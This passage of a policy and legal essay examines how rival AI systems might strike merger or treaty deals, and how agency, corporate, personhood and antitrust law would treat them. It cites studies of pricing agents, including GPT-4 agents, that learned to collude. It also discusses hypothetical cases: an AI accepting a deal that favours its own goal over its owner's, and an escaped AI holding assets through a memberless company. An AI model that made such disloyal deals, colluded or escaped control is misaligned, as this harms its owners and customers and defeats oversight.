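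In this model, conflict destroys nothing, so the whole gain from a deal comes from assuming that the owners are averse to risk. An owner indifferent to risk would value an even chance of winning at 5,000.5 units, and two such owners would gain nothing from a deal. Strong risk aversion seems reasonable for a government that mostly wants its people to be safe and rich, since a small fraction of future resources might be enough for that. It fits much less well with a leader who wants one ideology or religion to spread as far as possible, and who would value the second half of the universe about as much as the first. In the model, both sides also agree on the odds. Two governments that were each 80 percent sure of winning would still accept an even split here, but two that were each 95 percent sure would not.

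### A treaty with an AI to enforce it

Owners who agree on a split still face the commitment problem. Sanctions and a damaged reputation won't deter a side that is confident of winning outright by breaking the deal. Forethought considers several solutions. The two powers could grow in step, each watching the other closely enough to punish small violations before they become decisive. They could agree only on resources likely to be useful within twenty years and negotiate again later, although each might race for the best position before those talks. Each could also give an AI system the power to damage its own side if its government cheats, but the rival would have to check that the system works as described, since that government has an obvious motive to fake it.

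In the most ambitious version, the United States and China would jointly build an impartial military to enforce the deal. It would be strong enough to deter either of them and controlled by AI systems bound to the deal's terms. A human force of that kind would be a tempting target for anyone who could seize control of it. Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and have motives that are easy to verify, but this would be hard to achieve with neural networks.

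An enforcer has an easier job than a merged successor, because it has to stop violations of a list of terms, while a successor has to work out what both sides would want done with everything they own. The owners also keep their separate AI systems and can go on correcting them. But they have to give up that power over the enforcer, because it wouldn't deter anyone if either government could switch it off.

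Governments could also merge their systems gradually. Forethought points to the European Union, whose early members gradually combined their trade policy and competition regulation, and in many cases their currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable. Governments could instead build a single system together from the start. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out such a project and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The states involved would have no separate systems to merge, but they would still have to agree on whose aims the shared system serves and how much weight each state's aims get.

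Forethought is unsure but more hopeful than not about enforcement in general, and warns that human leaders may find the best mechanisms too strange to trust. This problem is worse because the gain from a deal is largest early on, when nobody has yet tested the technology that is supposed to enforce it.

### The fear of signing forever

If the technology does work, owners may worry that it would make a treaty between them too permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of values far into the future. AGI-based institutions could then pursue those values competently for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. A treaty between two owners could be one such statement. Preserving and enforcing it this way would solve Fearon's commitment problem almost completely, but any mistake in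 the treaty would last just as long.

According to Forethought, the main objection to early deals is that people would be making enormous decisions before they were wise enough to make them. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became very rich. A state could likewise sell its share of the stars too early and for too little.

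The essay suggests safeguards such as a cap on how much anyone can commit early, or a clause that voids a deal if an agreed-upon future AI model judges that the parties misunderstood what they were signing. Such a clause weakens commitment less than an ordinary right to revoke, because neither owner can trigger it alone. But voiding the deal still couldn't take back a trained model that the other side has copied.

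Each owner therefore wants a deal that it can correct but its rival can't escape. The nearest they can get is probably joint control, where neither can act without the other.

### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company in advance to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years as a typical trigger.

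OpenAI's clause is far from a value handshake, because the company that is behind would help the one that is ahead without reserving any weight for its own aims. It also covers the easiest case, in which the two projects have similar aims and little to compromise over. Even then, OpenAI would have to decide whether a competitor shared its values and whether it was time to help, and it would have strong commercial reasons to decide against helping.

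The clause's status is unclear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out five new principles for OpenAI, none of which contains the promise. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) compared them with the charter and concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But the new document doesn't mention or withdraw the charter, which OpenAI kept on its website after publishing the principles. In June, OpenAI (2026) said in a policy agenda that the five principles guide its work. The promise may still formally apply, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

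Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Companies can collaborate in this way without merging. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms this could take, including sharing computing power for safety research and jointly building models for safety testing. Fear of antitrust law may deter rival companies from doing so.

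Commercial competition gives owners a reason to refuse a merger, and Felstead doubts that public commitments to safety are enough to overcome it. OpenAI promised to step aside when it was a young nonprofit research group with comparatively little to lose. Desmarais reported that by April 2026 its rival Anthropic was valued at $800 billion, and OpenAI at about the same.

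## Can an AI system bind its owner in law?

An AI system that negotiates for its owner may agree to something before the owner knows about it. Whether the owner has to honor the agreement depends on rules that judges developed for human employees and brokers, and on a few statutes about automated trading. Under these rules, software can easily commit its owner to an ordinary purchase. Committing the owner to an AI merger is much harder, mainly because the law reserves decisions of that size for people.

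### What an agent can agree to

The law of agency covers people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals). American judges often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the rules by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors. An agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told or shown it, that the principal wants it to. For example, if a company tells its purchasing manager to spend up to $10,000 on computing time, she has actual authority to sign a contract for $8,000 of it.

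If an employee signs a $12,000 purchase contract that exceeds her spending limit, the company may still have to pay, because she may have apparent authority. The seller must reasonably believe that she is authorized to sign, and that belief has to come from something the company did, such as giving her the job and paying for her earlier orders without complaint. Her own assurance isn't enough, and a seller who knows about the limit can't hold the company to the contract.

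The company can also approve, or ratify, the $12,000 contract afterwards. This makes it binding as if she had had authority all along, but usually only if the company knew the important facts when it approved. If a company's own AI had misled it about a joint successor's goal, as happens to both governments in *AI 2027*, the company could argue that its approval wasn't valid.

AI systems don't fit these rules neatly. Powell explains in an article on agency law and AI that only a person can be a principal or an agent, and the Restatement classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On this view, when a company's software places an order, the company itself has placed it, much as if it had sent a letter. The company may find this order harder to disown than one placed by an employee, because it can argue that an employee exceeded her authority but can't argue that about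 a tool, which has no authority.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty, which is central to agency law. A human agent must put the principal's interests first. If a seller bribes a company's purchasing manager, the company can cancel the contract because the seller knew she was betraying it. A value handshake could raise the same issue. Suppose A's goal differs from its owner's, and A agrees to merge because its own goal will get a weight of 0.58. B, which has read A's code, knows that A's owner will get nothing. If a court treated A as an agent, the owner could reject this side deal because B knew A was disloyal. If A is only a tool, the owner would probably have to argue that the deal was a mistake.

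### Contracts that no person reads

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. This rule is in section 14, which appears in Minnesota law as Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions*. An electronic agent is a program that acts without a person's review, and it has none of a human agent's duties.

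E-SIGN, a federal statute from 2000, stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it. The rule applies only if the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind, and E-SIGN doesn't specify when the law does so.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) comes from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding who an automated system's actions belong to. If they haven't, an action belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't escape responsibility merely because the outcome was unexpected.

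Under an exception in Article 8, the other party can't rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. An AI merger might be the clearest case for the exception. A company that deploys software to buy computing time doesn't expect it to give away the company, and a rival's AI would surely infer that.

The model law has no force in a country until that country's legislature enacts it. Meanwhile, businesses can write similar rules into their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute had not adopted them as of May.

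### A sale at 250 times the market price

The best-known court case about a bargain between programs began in April 2017, when a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, left its market with almost no offers. The exchange's software wrongly classed some traders who had borrowed money as short of collateral, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for about 309 ether, which would have sold for around 12 bitcoins at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

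In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract. Quoine's own terms said that completed trades were irreversible, but it argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had mistakenly believed they were trading near the market price and B2C2 had known this. Most of the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer had believed, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the price as a precaution in case the program lost its market data, and the court didn't find that he had meant to exploit someone else's mistake. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract by four votes to one.

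The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let the reversal stand. His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades, and any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test suits a program whose author chose the price, but nobody chooses a trained neural network's offers that way. If B persuaded A to accept terms that no human owner would want, B's developers might truthfully say they had never considered the possibility. A's owner could then lose under the majority's test even if B itself had fully understood the situation. Mance's approach would protect the owner better because it doesn't depend on what anyone thought while building the system.

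### Taking authority back

Agency depends on consent, so a principal can normally withdraw an agent's authority even after promising not to. The agent may be able to claim damages but can't keep acting for the principal.

Revoking an agent's authority affects only what the agent does afterward. If the purchasing manager signs a contract at ten o'clock and the company dismisses her at eleven, the contract stands. Her apparent authority may continue after that, since a seller who hasn't heard about her dismissal can reasonably take another order from her at noon. Two AI systems could make thousands of contracts in an hour. An owner who wants to stop them should therefore warn the other side as well as switch off its own system.

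The main exception is a power that someone holds to protect an interest of their own, which the Restatement calls a power given as security. In *Hunt v. Rousmanier* (1823), a man borrowed money and gave the lender a power to sell his share of two ships if he didn't repay. He died insolvent, and the US Supreme Court held that the power ended when he died because the lender had no interest in the ships themselves. Under the wider modern rule, a power can survive revocation if it protects a right to property or secures a duty that someone owes, so a lender in the same position today would probably keep it.

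B would like to hold such a power over A's resources after a merger, but it probably couldn't hold one for its own benefit, because an AI system can't own property and nobody can owe it a legal duty. The law therefore doesn't recognize B's stake as its own, though that stake may be a share of 0.42.

B's owner could hold the power instead. For example, A's owner could give B's owner an irrevocable power to take over a data centre if A's owner tries to rewrite the joint successor. B's software might even carry out the takeover as its owner's tool. A's owner would then lose more from revocation, which would perhaps make it less likely than the 31 percent that B can tolerate in the earlier example. But the arrangement protects B only as long as B's owner wants to enforce the deal, and B's owner has its own motive to rewrite the successor.

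### Handing over a whole company

Corporate law treats a company's transfer of all its chips, data and models to a joint successor very differently from a purchase. OpenAI and Anthropic both operate through Delaware corporations. Delaware law requires every member of a corporation's board to be a natural person, which rules out an AI director. Before the company can sell, lease or exchange all or substantially all of its assets, the board must resolve that the terms are in the company's best interests. Holders of a majority of all outstanding voting shares must then approve the deal at a meeting called with at least 20 days' notice.

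A company merger normally needs the approval of the board and of a majority of the outstanding shares, so stockholders who don't vote count against the deal. If a company has 100 million voting shares and stockholders vote 45 million in favor and 15 million against, the proposal fails, even though three-quarters of the votes cast were in favor.

The directors also have to understand what they're approving. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for agreeing to sell their company after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. Directors can rely in good faith on experts they have chosen carefully. But Delaware's statute refers to an expert as a person, so it isn't clear how much a report by the AI that negotiated the deal would protect directors.

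The company also has to get something in return, and the weight given to A's goal in the successor may be worth nothing to its stockholders. Delaware judges call it waste when a company gets almost nothing in an exchange, and traditionally even a majority of stockholders can't approve waste over the objection of the rest. The owners would probably need to turn the merger into a deal between companies, in which each gets shares in a new company that owns the successor.

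An AI system with a mandate to spend up to $10,000 can bind its owner when it buys $500 worth of computing time from another company's AI. The board has already delegated decisions of this kind, the seller has no reason to suspect a problem, and UETA allows the contract to form without anyone reading it. The same system could not transfer the whole company this way. Its owner would not have authorized the transfer, and the other side could not reasonably believe otherwise, because the law requiring a stockholder vote is public.

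Splitting the transfer into small purchases probably wouldn't avoid the vote. If A sent a tenth of the company's assets at a time under a single plan, a court could treat the ten instalments as one sale.

A bigger gap may arise when both systems adopt the same goal but the chips stay where they are. Corporate law requires a stockholder vote to sell substantially all of a company's assets, but not to change a model's goal. A manager with authority to install software updates might be able to approve that change without stockholders ever hearing about it.

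### Laws against AI personhood

Some of these difficulties would disappear if an AI system could be a legal person, as a corporation is, because it could then own the chips and sign the contract itself. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills since 2022 to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons, some of which also declare that AI can't be conscious. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

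Idaho's legislature acted first, in 2022. Its one-paragraph statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) is more thorough, prohibiting courts, the legislature and other public bodies from granting or recognizing AI personhood. The ban covers the rights of a company as well as those of a human being.

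Tennessee's simpler law now excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the meaning of "person" throughout the state code. It received its chapter number on April 28, 2026, according to the bill-tracking website FastDemocracy. The original bill, in LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025), expressly kept corporations within the definition.

HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that a similar bill passed Oklahoma's House of Representatives by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 but stalled in the state Senate. Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further than the laws in force. It would prevent AI systems from owning property, bearing liability, marrying or holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

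The bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, also chairs the House technology committee. In November 2026 he told News 5 Cleveland that none of the eight AI bills in his committee, including one to prevent AI marriage, was ready for a vote (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*). Lawmakers had until mid-December to pass them. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that state legislator Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

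Tony Rost objects in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that none of these measures expires or requires anyone to review the science. His complaint is fair, though a later legislature could repeal any of them. A court may also strike down Utah's law. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged it for violating the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026. Even without these laws, no US state treats an AI system as a person, so their main effect for now is to stop judges from granting that status on their own.

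A separate group of rules prevents owners from blaming the AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved passengers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay compensation.

California has put a similar principle into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by saying that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. The statute is about harm, so it wouldn't by itself make a merger agreement binding. But if A gave customers' private data to a joint successor and the customers sued, A's owner couldn't use A's autonomy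 as a defense.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software could get many of the benefits of legal personhood without any new law. A person would first set up a limited liability company, whose owners are called members. The company's operating agreement, which sets its internal rules, would require it to follow a program's decisions. The founder would then resign as the only member. The company would still be a legal person that could own property, sign contracts and sue, and the program would run it.

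Under the model statute that Bayern relied on, a company with no members dissolves after 90 days. He read this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. If that reading failed, two such companies could own each other, so each would always have a member.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer has argued that Bayern misreads the statutes and that courts would not allow a result the drafters never intended. The answer also depends on the state. In Delaware, a company that loses its last member dissolves unless someone joins it, so the simplest version of Bayern's approach would not work there.

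Most of the personhood laws don't clearly close this route. In Utah, a court could say it was recognizing the company's rights, not those of the AI that runs it. Tennessee's definition leads to much the same result. Idaho's statute protects business entities that state law recognized before July 2022, but it isn't clear whether this means particular companies or types of company. Ohio's proposed ban on AI leadership comes closest to stopping the arrangement. However, a company's internal affairs are usually governed by the law of the place where it was formed, so a founder could register it elsewhere.

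A memberless company would be most useful to an AI that already has no owner, like the escaped Agent-4. It could hold Agent-4's assets, and even a power given as security over someone else's assets. It would be much less useful to an AI that still works for a company, because that company would still own the chips until its directors and stockholders agreed to transfer them.

### What a court could undo

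A court is most useful before a company transfers its assets. Stockholders who learn that a transfer is about to happen without a vote can ask a judge to stop it. After the transfer, a judge can set the deal aside because nobody with authority approved it, or because of fraud or a serious mistake, and can order the return of money, buildings and chips. Courts also refuse to enforce agreements that break antitrust law.

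A judge may still award money instead of restoring what each side had. In the Quoine case, the trial judge declined to order Quoine to return the bitcoins because their price had risen so much, and left B2C2 with a claim for damages. An owner that had lost its only advanced AI system would find money a poor substitute.

A trained model is harder to recover than a data centre. Regulators have forced companies to delete models, as in 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. But a deletion order works only if the company obeys and someone can check that no copies remain. If a joint successor has learned from both sides' data, nobody knows how to remove one side's contribution cleanly. The order also has to reach someone who can carry it out. An American judge can punish an American company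 for refusing, but has little power over the Chinese government or a program running on servers abroad.

An agreement written as software can keep running whatever a court decides. Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments, runs on programs that its developers gave up the power to change. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, but the programs kept running. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the unchangeable programs weren't property the Treasury could block, because nobody could own or control them. If two AI systems wrote a merger agreement into programs like these, it would not need a judge to enforce it, though it could bind only their digital money and not their chips.

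## Would antitrust law treat a deal between rivals' AI systems as an illegal agreement?

Two rival companies might be able to give their AI systems the same goal without a stockholder vote, as long as the chips stay where they are. Antitrust law would be harder to avoid. It bans agreements between rivals that restrain competition, and it lets governments block company mergers that would do the same. An AI merger could fall under either rule, though a few kinds would fall under neither.

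### Two sets of rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute from 1890, outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, are illegal per se, so nobody has to prove they did any harm. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, by whether they substantially harm competition in a particular market.

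Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements between companies and makes them void. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate to avoid the risks of competing without reaching an agreement. A deal can be exempt from the ban if it brings benefits that consumers share and meets some further conditions.

The main US rule on company mergers is section 7 of the Clayton Act (1914). It forbids a company from buying another's shares or assets if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. Companies have to notify the government of most deals above a threshold, about $134 million in 2026, and then usually wait 30 days before closing. Investigators who want more information can extend the wait by months.

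Until the waiting period ends, the companies must operate as separate businesses. Breaking this rule is called gun-jumping. In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because the buyers had taken control of the third company's drilling plans and customer dealings too early. The penalty was about 0.4 percent of the deal's value of about $1.4 billion.

Two AI systems that could merge in an afternoon would have to stay separate for a month or more if their merger counted as an acquisition. Preparing for the merger could also raise antitrust problems, because a value handshake depends on each system inspecting the other, and a system that sets prices contains its owner's pricing plans. Companies planning a merger normally show such information only to a "clean team" that has no part in setting prices. An AI system might do the same by using a separate copy to inspect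 the other system, report only whether the merger is safe, and then shut down.

### When do two bodies count as one?

A company can't break section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing with itself. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether a company can conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns. Copperweld had bought Regal, a steel tubing maker, and the two tried to obstruct a new competitor founded by a former Regal manager. After Copperweld sent a warning letter to a supplier, the supplier cancelled the competitor's order for a tubing mill, and the competitor opened nine months late. A jury found a conspiracy and awarded about $2.5 million, which the law automatically tripled.

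The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It compared a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary to a team of horses with a single driver, and noted that the parent can take full control whenever the subsidiary stops serving the parent's interests. By this test, any number of AI copies that one company controls count as a single decision-maker.

The Court admitted that this leaves a gap, because one large firm can restrain trade as much as two smaller firms acting together. If an owner bought a competitor and replaced the competitor's AI with copies of its own, as in Dai's argument about economies of scale, the purchase would face review. After that, section 1 would no longer apply to cooperation between the two parts of the combined company, though a separate ban on monopolization would.

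AI systems that belong to rivals, by contrast, are under separate control, because each owner can correct its own system at any moment. The Court's explanation of why conspiracies are dangerous also fits an AI merger closely. Parties that used to pursue separate interests begin to act as one, which "suddenly increases the economic power moving in one particular direction".

The owners might reply that their systems became one when they adopted a common goal. The teams of the National Football League made a similar argument in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), saying that they acted as a single business when they licensed their logos. They had pooled their trademarks in a joint company, which gave one manufacturer an exclusive licence to make caps with team logos. American Needle, a capmaker that lost its licence, sued. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the teams'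 argument. Lindsay (2019), in *American Needle Ten Years Later*, explains that putting separate businesses under one organization doesn't settle whether they count as one business. A court has to ask whether the agreement joins "independent centers of decisionmaking".

The US government had proposed a test more favorable to AI mergers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it argued that companies are legally incapable of conspiring about a part of their business that they have "effectively merged", provided that the restraint doesn't significantly affect competition elsewhere. The Court found it unnecessary to adopt this test. Two AI companies that merged only their AI systems seem unlikely to meet it anyway, since they would probably still compete for customers and staff.

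### High prices without a word

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B each set the price of one company's product. The products are similar, cost nothing to make, and each sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units a day, where *p* is its own price in dollars and *r* is the rival's. If each system cares only about its own company's profit and takes the other's price as given, both end up charging $4. They would earn more at $6, but then each could gain by undercutting the other:

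| A's price | B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $4.00 | $32.00 | $32.00 | $64.00 |
| $6.00 | $6.00 | $36.00 | $36.00 | $72.00 |
| $4.50 | $6.00 | $40.50 | $27.00 | $67.50 |

Undercutting earns A an extra $4.50 for one day. If B responds by charging $4 from then on, A loses $4 on every later day. A and B will therefore both keep their prices at $6, without needing to exchange messages, as long as each values tomorrow's profit at more than about 53 percent of today's.

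*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs would learn this by themselves. Two programs sold competing products in a simulated market and chose among 15 prices in every round. They knew nothing about the market at first and remembered only the previous round's prices. Each began by trying prices at random and kept a score of how well each price had done in each situation. Gradually, it chose the prices with the best scores more often.

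Across 1,000 runs for each setting, the programs usually captured 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did the same, and both prices then climbed back to the old level over several rounds. One would expect this pattern if the threat of punishment was holding prices up. This share of the extra profit fell to 64 percent with three programs and 56 percent with four.

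The programs learned slowly, needing about 850,000 rounds in the main setting, or more than a year and a half at one round a minute. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, removed most of this delay by using GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The agents played 300 rounds in a market of the same kind. They saw past prices and profits, wrote notes to themselves, and were told to maximize long-run profit. No one told them to collude, but they charged more than competing sellers would. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Agents warned against undermining profitability charged more than agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more.

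There is less evidence from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, but had to infer from price patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it, which looks more like weaker competition than like one station getting better at setting prices. Other simulations suggest that the result depends on how the programs learn. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found much more competitive prices when programs also learned from what they would have earned at prices they hadn't charged.

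The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed this research in *AI and collusion* (March 2026). The review cites newer work by Keppo and colleagues, who find that more agents, and more varied ones, can reduce the risk of collusion. The CMA describes the field as still emerging, with no overall consensus.

In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, software engineers Jain and Kiran (2025) ran a small test in which two agents based on Google's Gemini decided how much of two products to make. With instructions about efficiency, each agent took over one product after two rounds, while agents given instructions about dominating the market had only partly specialized by the fifth. Jain and Kiran interpret the specialization as dividing a market. But companies that are better at making different products might also specialize for ordinary competitive reasons, so ten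 rounds of each version can't show that the agents were colluding.

Even if A and B learned to charge $6 in this way, their owners would probably not have broken section 1, which requires an agreement. Two petrol stations can raise their prices together without one by watching each other's signs. At a conference reported by MLex (2026), the law professor Eric Posner said that algorithms instructed only to maximize revenue arrive at a similar strategy faster than people do. He doubted that traditional antitrust law can deal with this, partly because a judge can hardly order a company to set prices while ignoring everything it can see. The CMA, however, can investigate a whole market and impose remedies without establishing that the companies agreed.

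### Sharing the same software

Most of the court cases so far concern software that competitors share. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same program for recommending room prices. The hotels had adopted it at different times over about a decade. The guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other to use it, and they didn't allege that the program used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The Ninth Circuit held that buying the same software, followed by higher prices, isn't enough to state a claim. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026 (Perlman 2026, *Justices Won't Review Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Pricing Suit*).

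Three months later, another appeals court revived a lawsuit over the same company's software. In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, guests of Atlantic City casino hotels did allege that the program combined the hotels' private data. They also alleged that the hotels accepted about 90 percent of its recommendations. According to Mondaq's *Room Rate Roulette*, hotels could allegedly override a price only in "need and extreme circumstances", and the software scored them on how often they did so. The court found a price-fixing agreement plausible even though the hotels kept the final say. It decided only whether the case could go forward, so the claims about how the software worked have not yet been proved.

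The US Justice Department took a similar view of RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. It sued in 2024, alleging that competing landlords had supplied private data to a system that helped them align their rents. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that the department conceded that landlords rejected most of the recommendations for new leases. Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents, and any such data it uses for training must be at least 12 months old. The court had given the settlement at least preliminary approval by May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

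The settlement binds only RealPage, but its training rule would complicate building a joint successor if regulators demanded it in other cases, because the natural way to build one is to train it on both companies' current data. If the successor then set prices for both companies, it would do what the Atlantic City software allegedly did, but with better information and without anyone having to accept its recommendations.

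California has also changed its statute, with AB 325, in force since January 2026. It bans using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coercing anyone into following the algorithm's recommendations. A common pricing algorithm is any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data, even public data, to influence prices or other commercial terms. The law also makes it easier to sue, because plaintiffs don't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A joint successor that set prices for two companies would fit the definition. It is less clear whether two separate systems with the same goal would.

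### Agents that make promises

Suppose one company's AI system sends a rival's system the message "I will charge $6 if you will", and the rival's system accepts. If the companies' sales managers did this, it would be price-fixing, which is illegal per se. When AI systems do it, it is unclear whether the companies have agreed to anything.

Companies can be liable for what employees do against orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local association. Company policy prohibited this, and the manager had told the agent not to do it. An appeals court still upheld the company's conviction under the Sherman Act. If a court instead treats A as a tool, the company may find it even harder to deny responsibility for the message. But American judges usually look for a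 conscious commitment to a common scheme, and no person at either company had one. No court seems to have decided this point for AI systems that negotiate by themselves.

European law offers a little more guidance. The European Commission's guidelines, quoted by Prompers, Ford and colleagues in *Agentic AI*, treat an algorithm like an employee or consultant under the company's direction or control, so the company is responsible for what it does. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian booking system had sent competing travel agencies a notice that it was capping their online discounts at 3 percent. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew about the notice and did not object could be presumed to have joined in, but that sending the notice did not by itself prove that they knew about it.

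If B's owner sees A's offer in a log and lets B go on trading, the owner is in much the same position as a travel agency that read the notice. An owner who never reads the logs could argue that it didn't know about the offer, though that argument is weaker if it chose not to look.

### One goal for two companies

Now suppose A and B both adopt the goal of maximizing the two companies' combined profit. Each will charge $6. Undercutting would raise A's profit to $40.50 but lower the total from $72 to $67.50, so A no longer does it. The systems don't have to discuss prices or threaten each other, so an investigator who looked for secret messages or sudden price wars would find nothing.

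If the owners approved the common goal, the case is simple even though pricing provides no evidence. Their agreement to adopt the goal is the illegal act, and a court could treat it as price-fixing even if it never mentioned a price. In *Copperweld*, the Supreme Court used the phrase "unity of purpose or a common design" for something that can reveal a conspiracy and also for something a parent company and its subsidiary always have. Two rivals can't become a single company just by agreeing to share a purpose.

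The companies could try to have the arrangement treated as a merger. In the United States this probably wouldn't work if neither company bought the other's shares or assets. EU merger rules are broader. The European Commission accepts that independent companies can merge in fact without merging legally if they put their businesses under permanent common economic management. An AI that ran both companies might count. But if either owner can still withdraw its system, the management isn't permanent, and the ban on anticompetitive agreements applies. Owners who keep their AI systems corrigible would therefore find it harder to have the arrangement treated as a merger.

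If the companies gave their assets to a joint successor, US merger control would apply as usual. Dai proposed moving the assets in small instalments for reasons of trust, but the companies might still have to notify the authorities, because the filing rules disregard structures chosen to avoid them. An approved merger would make the two businesses one, so section 1 would no longer apply between them. Approval would be unlikely if they were the only two firms in the market.

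### Deals outside the market

Antitrust law applies most clearly to an AI merger when two companies sell competing products, because the merger removes a choice customers had. The law covers more than prices. Steptoe warns that AI tools that learn from competitors' private data could also steer companies towards different regions or customers. An agreement between AI companies to divide up research might also restrict competition, and in 2026 it was disputed whether they could lawfully slow down together.

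In the value handshake in Alexander's essay, the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI settle who gets the universe. They aren't competing for customers, and their deal need not raise any price. Deals between governments are also largely beyond antitrust law. The Sherman Act doesn't apply to the US government, and foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts except over their commercial activities. Section 1 would therefore be of little use for stopping a merger between American and Chinese military systems.

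### A reason to forbid side deals

Antitrust penalties apply to companies and people. In the United States, a company can be fined up to $100 million for each offence, and sometimes more, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The maximum fine in the EU and the UK is 10 percent of worldwide turnover. Prosecutors in an American criminal case must prove intent, so a deal that no human knew about is more likely to lead to a civil lawsuit.

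Even a civil lawsuit can make collusion unprofitable. In the pricing example, each company earns an extra $4 a day from the higher price. Its customers overpay by $2 on each of 6 units, or $12 a day, and American law lets them recover three times that amount. If they all sued successfully, the company would owe $36 for each day of collusion. An owner who cares only about money should therefore forbid the deal if the chance of having to pay is more than about 11 percent.

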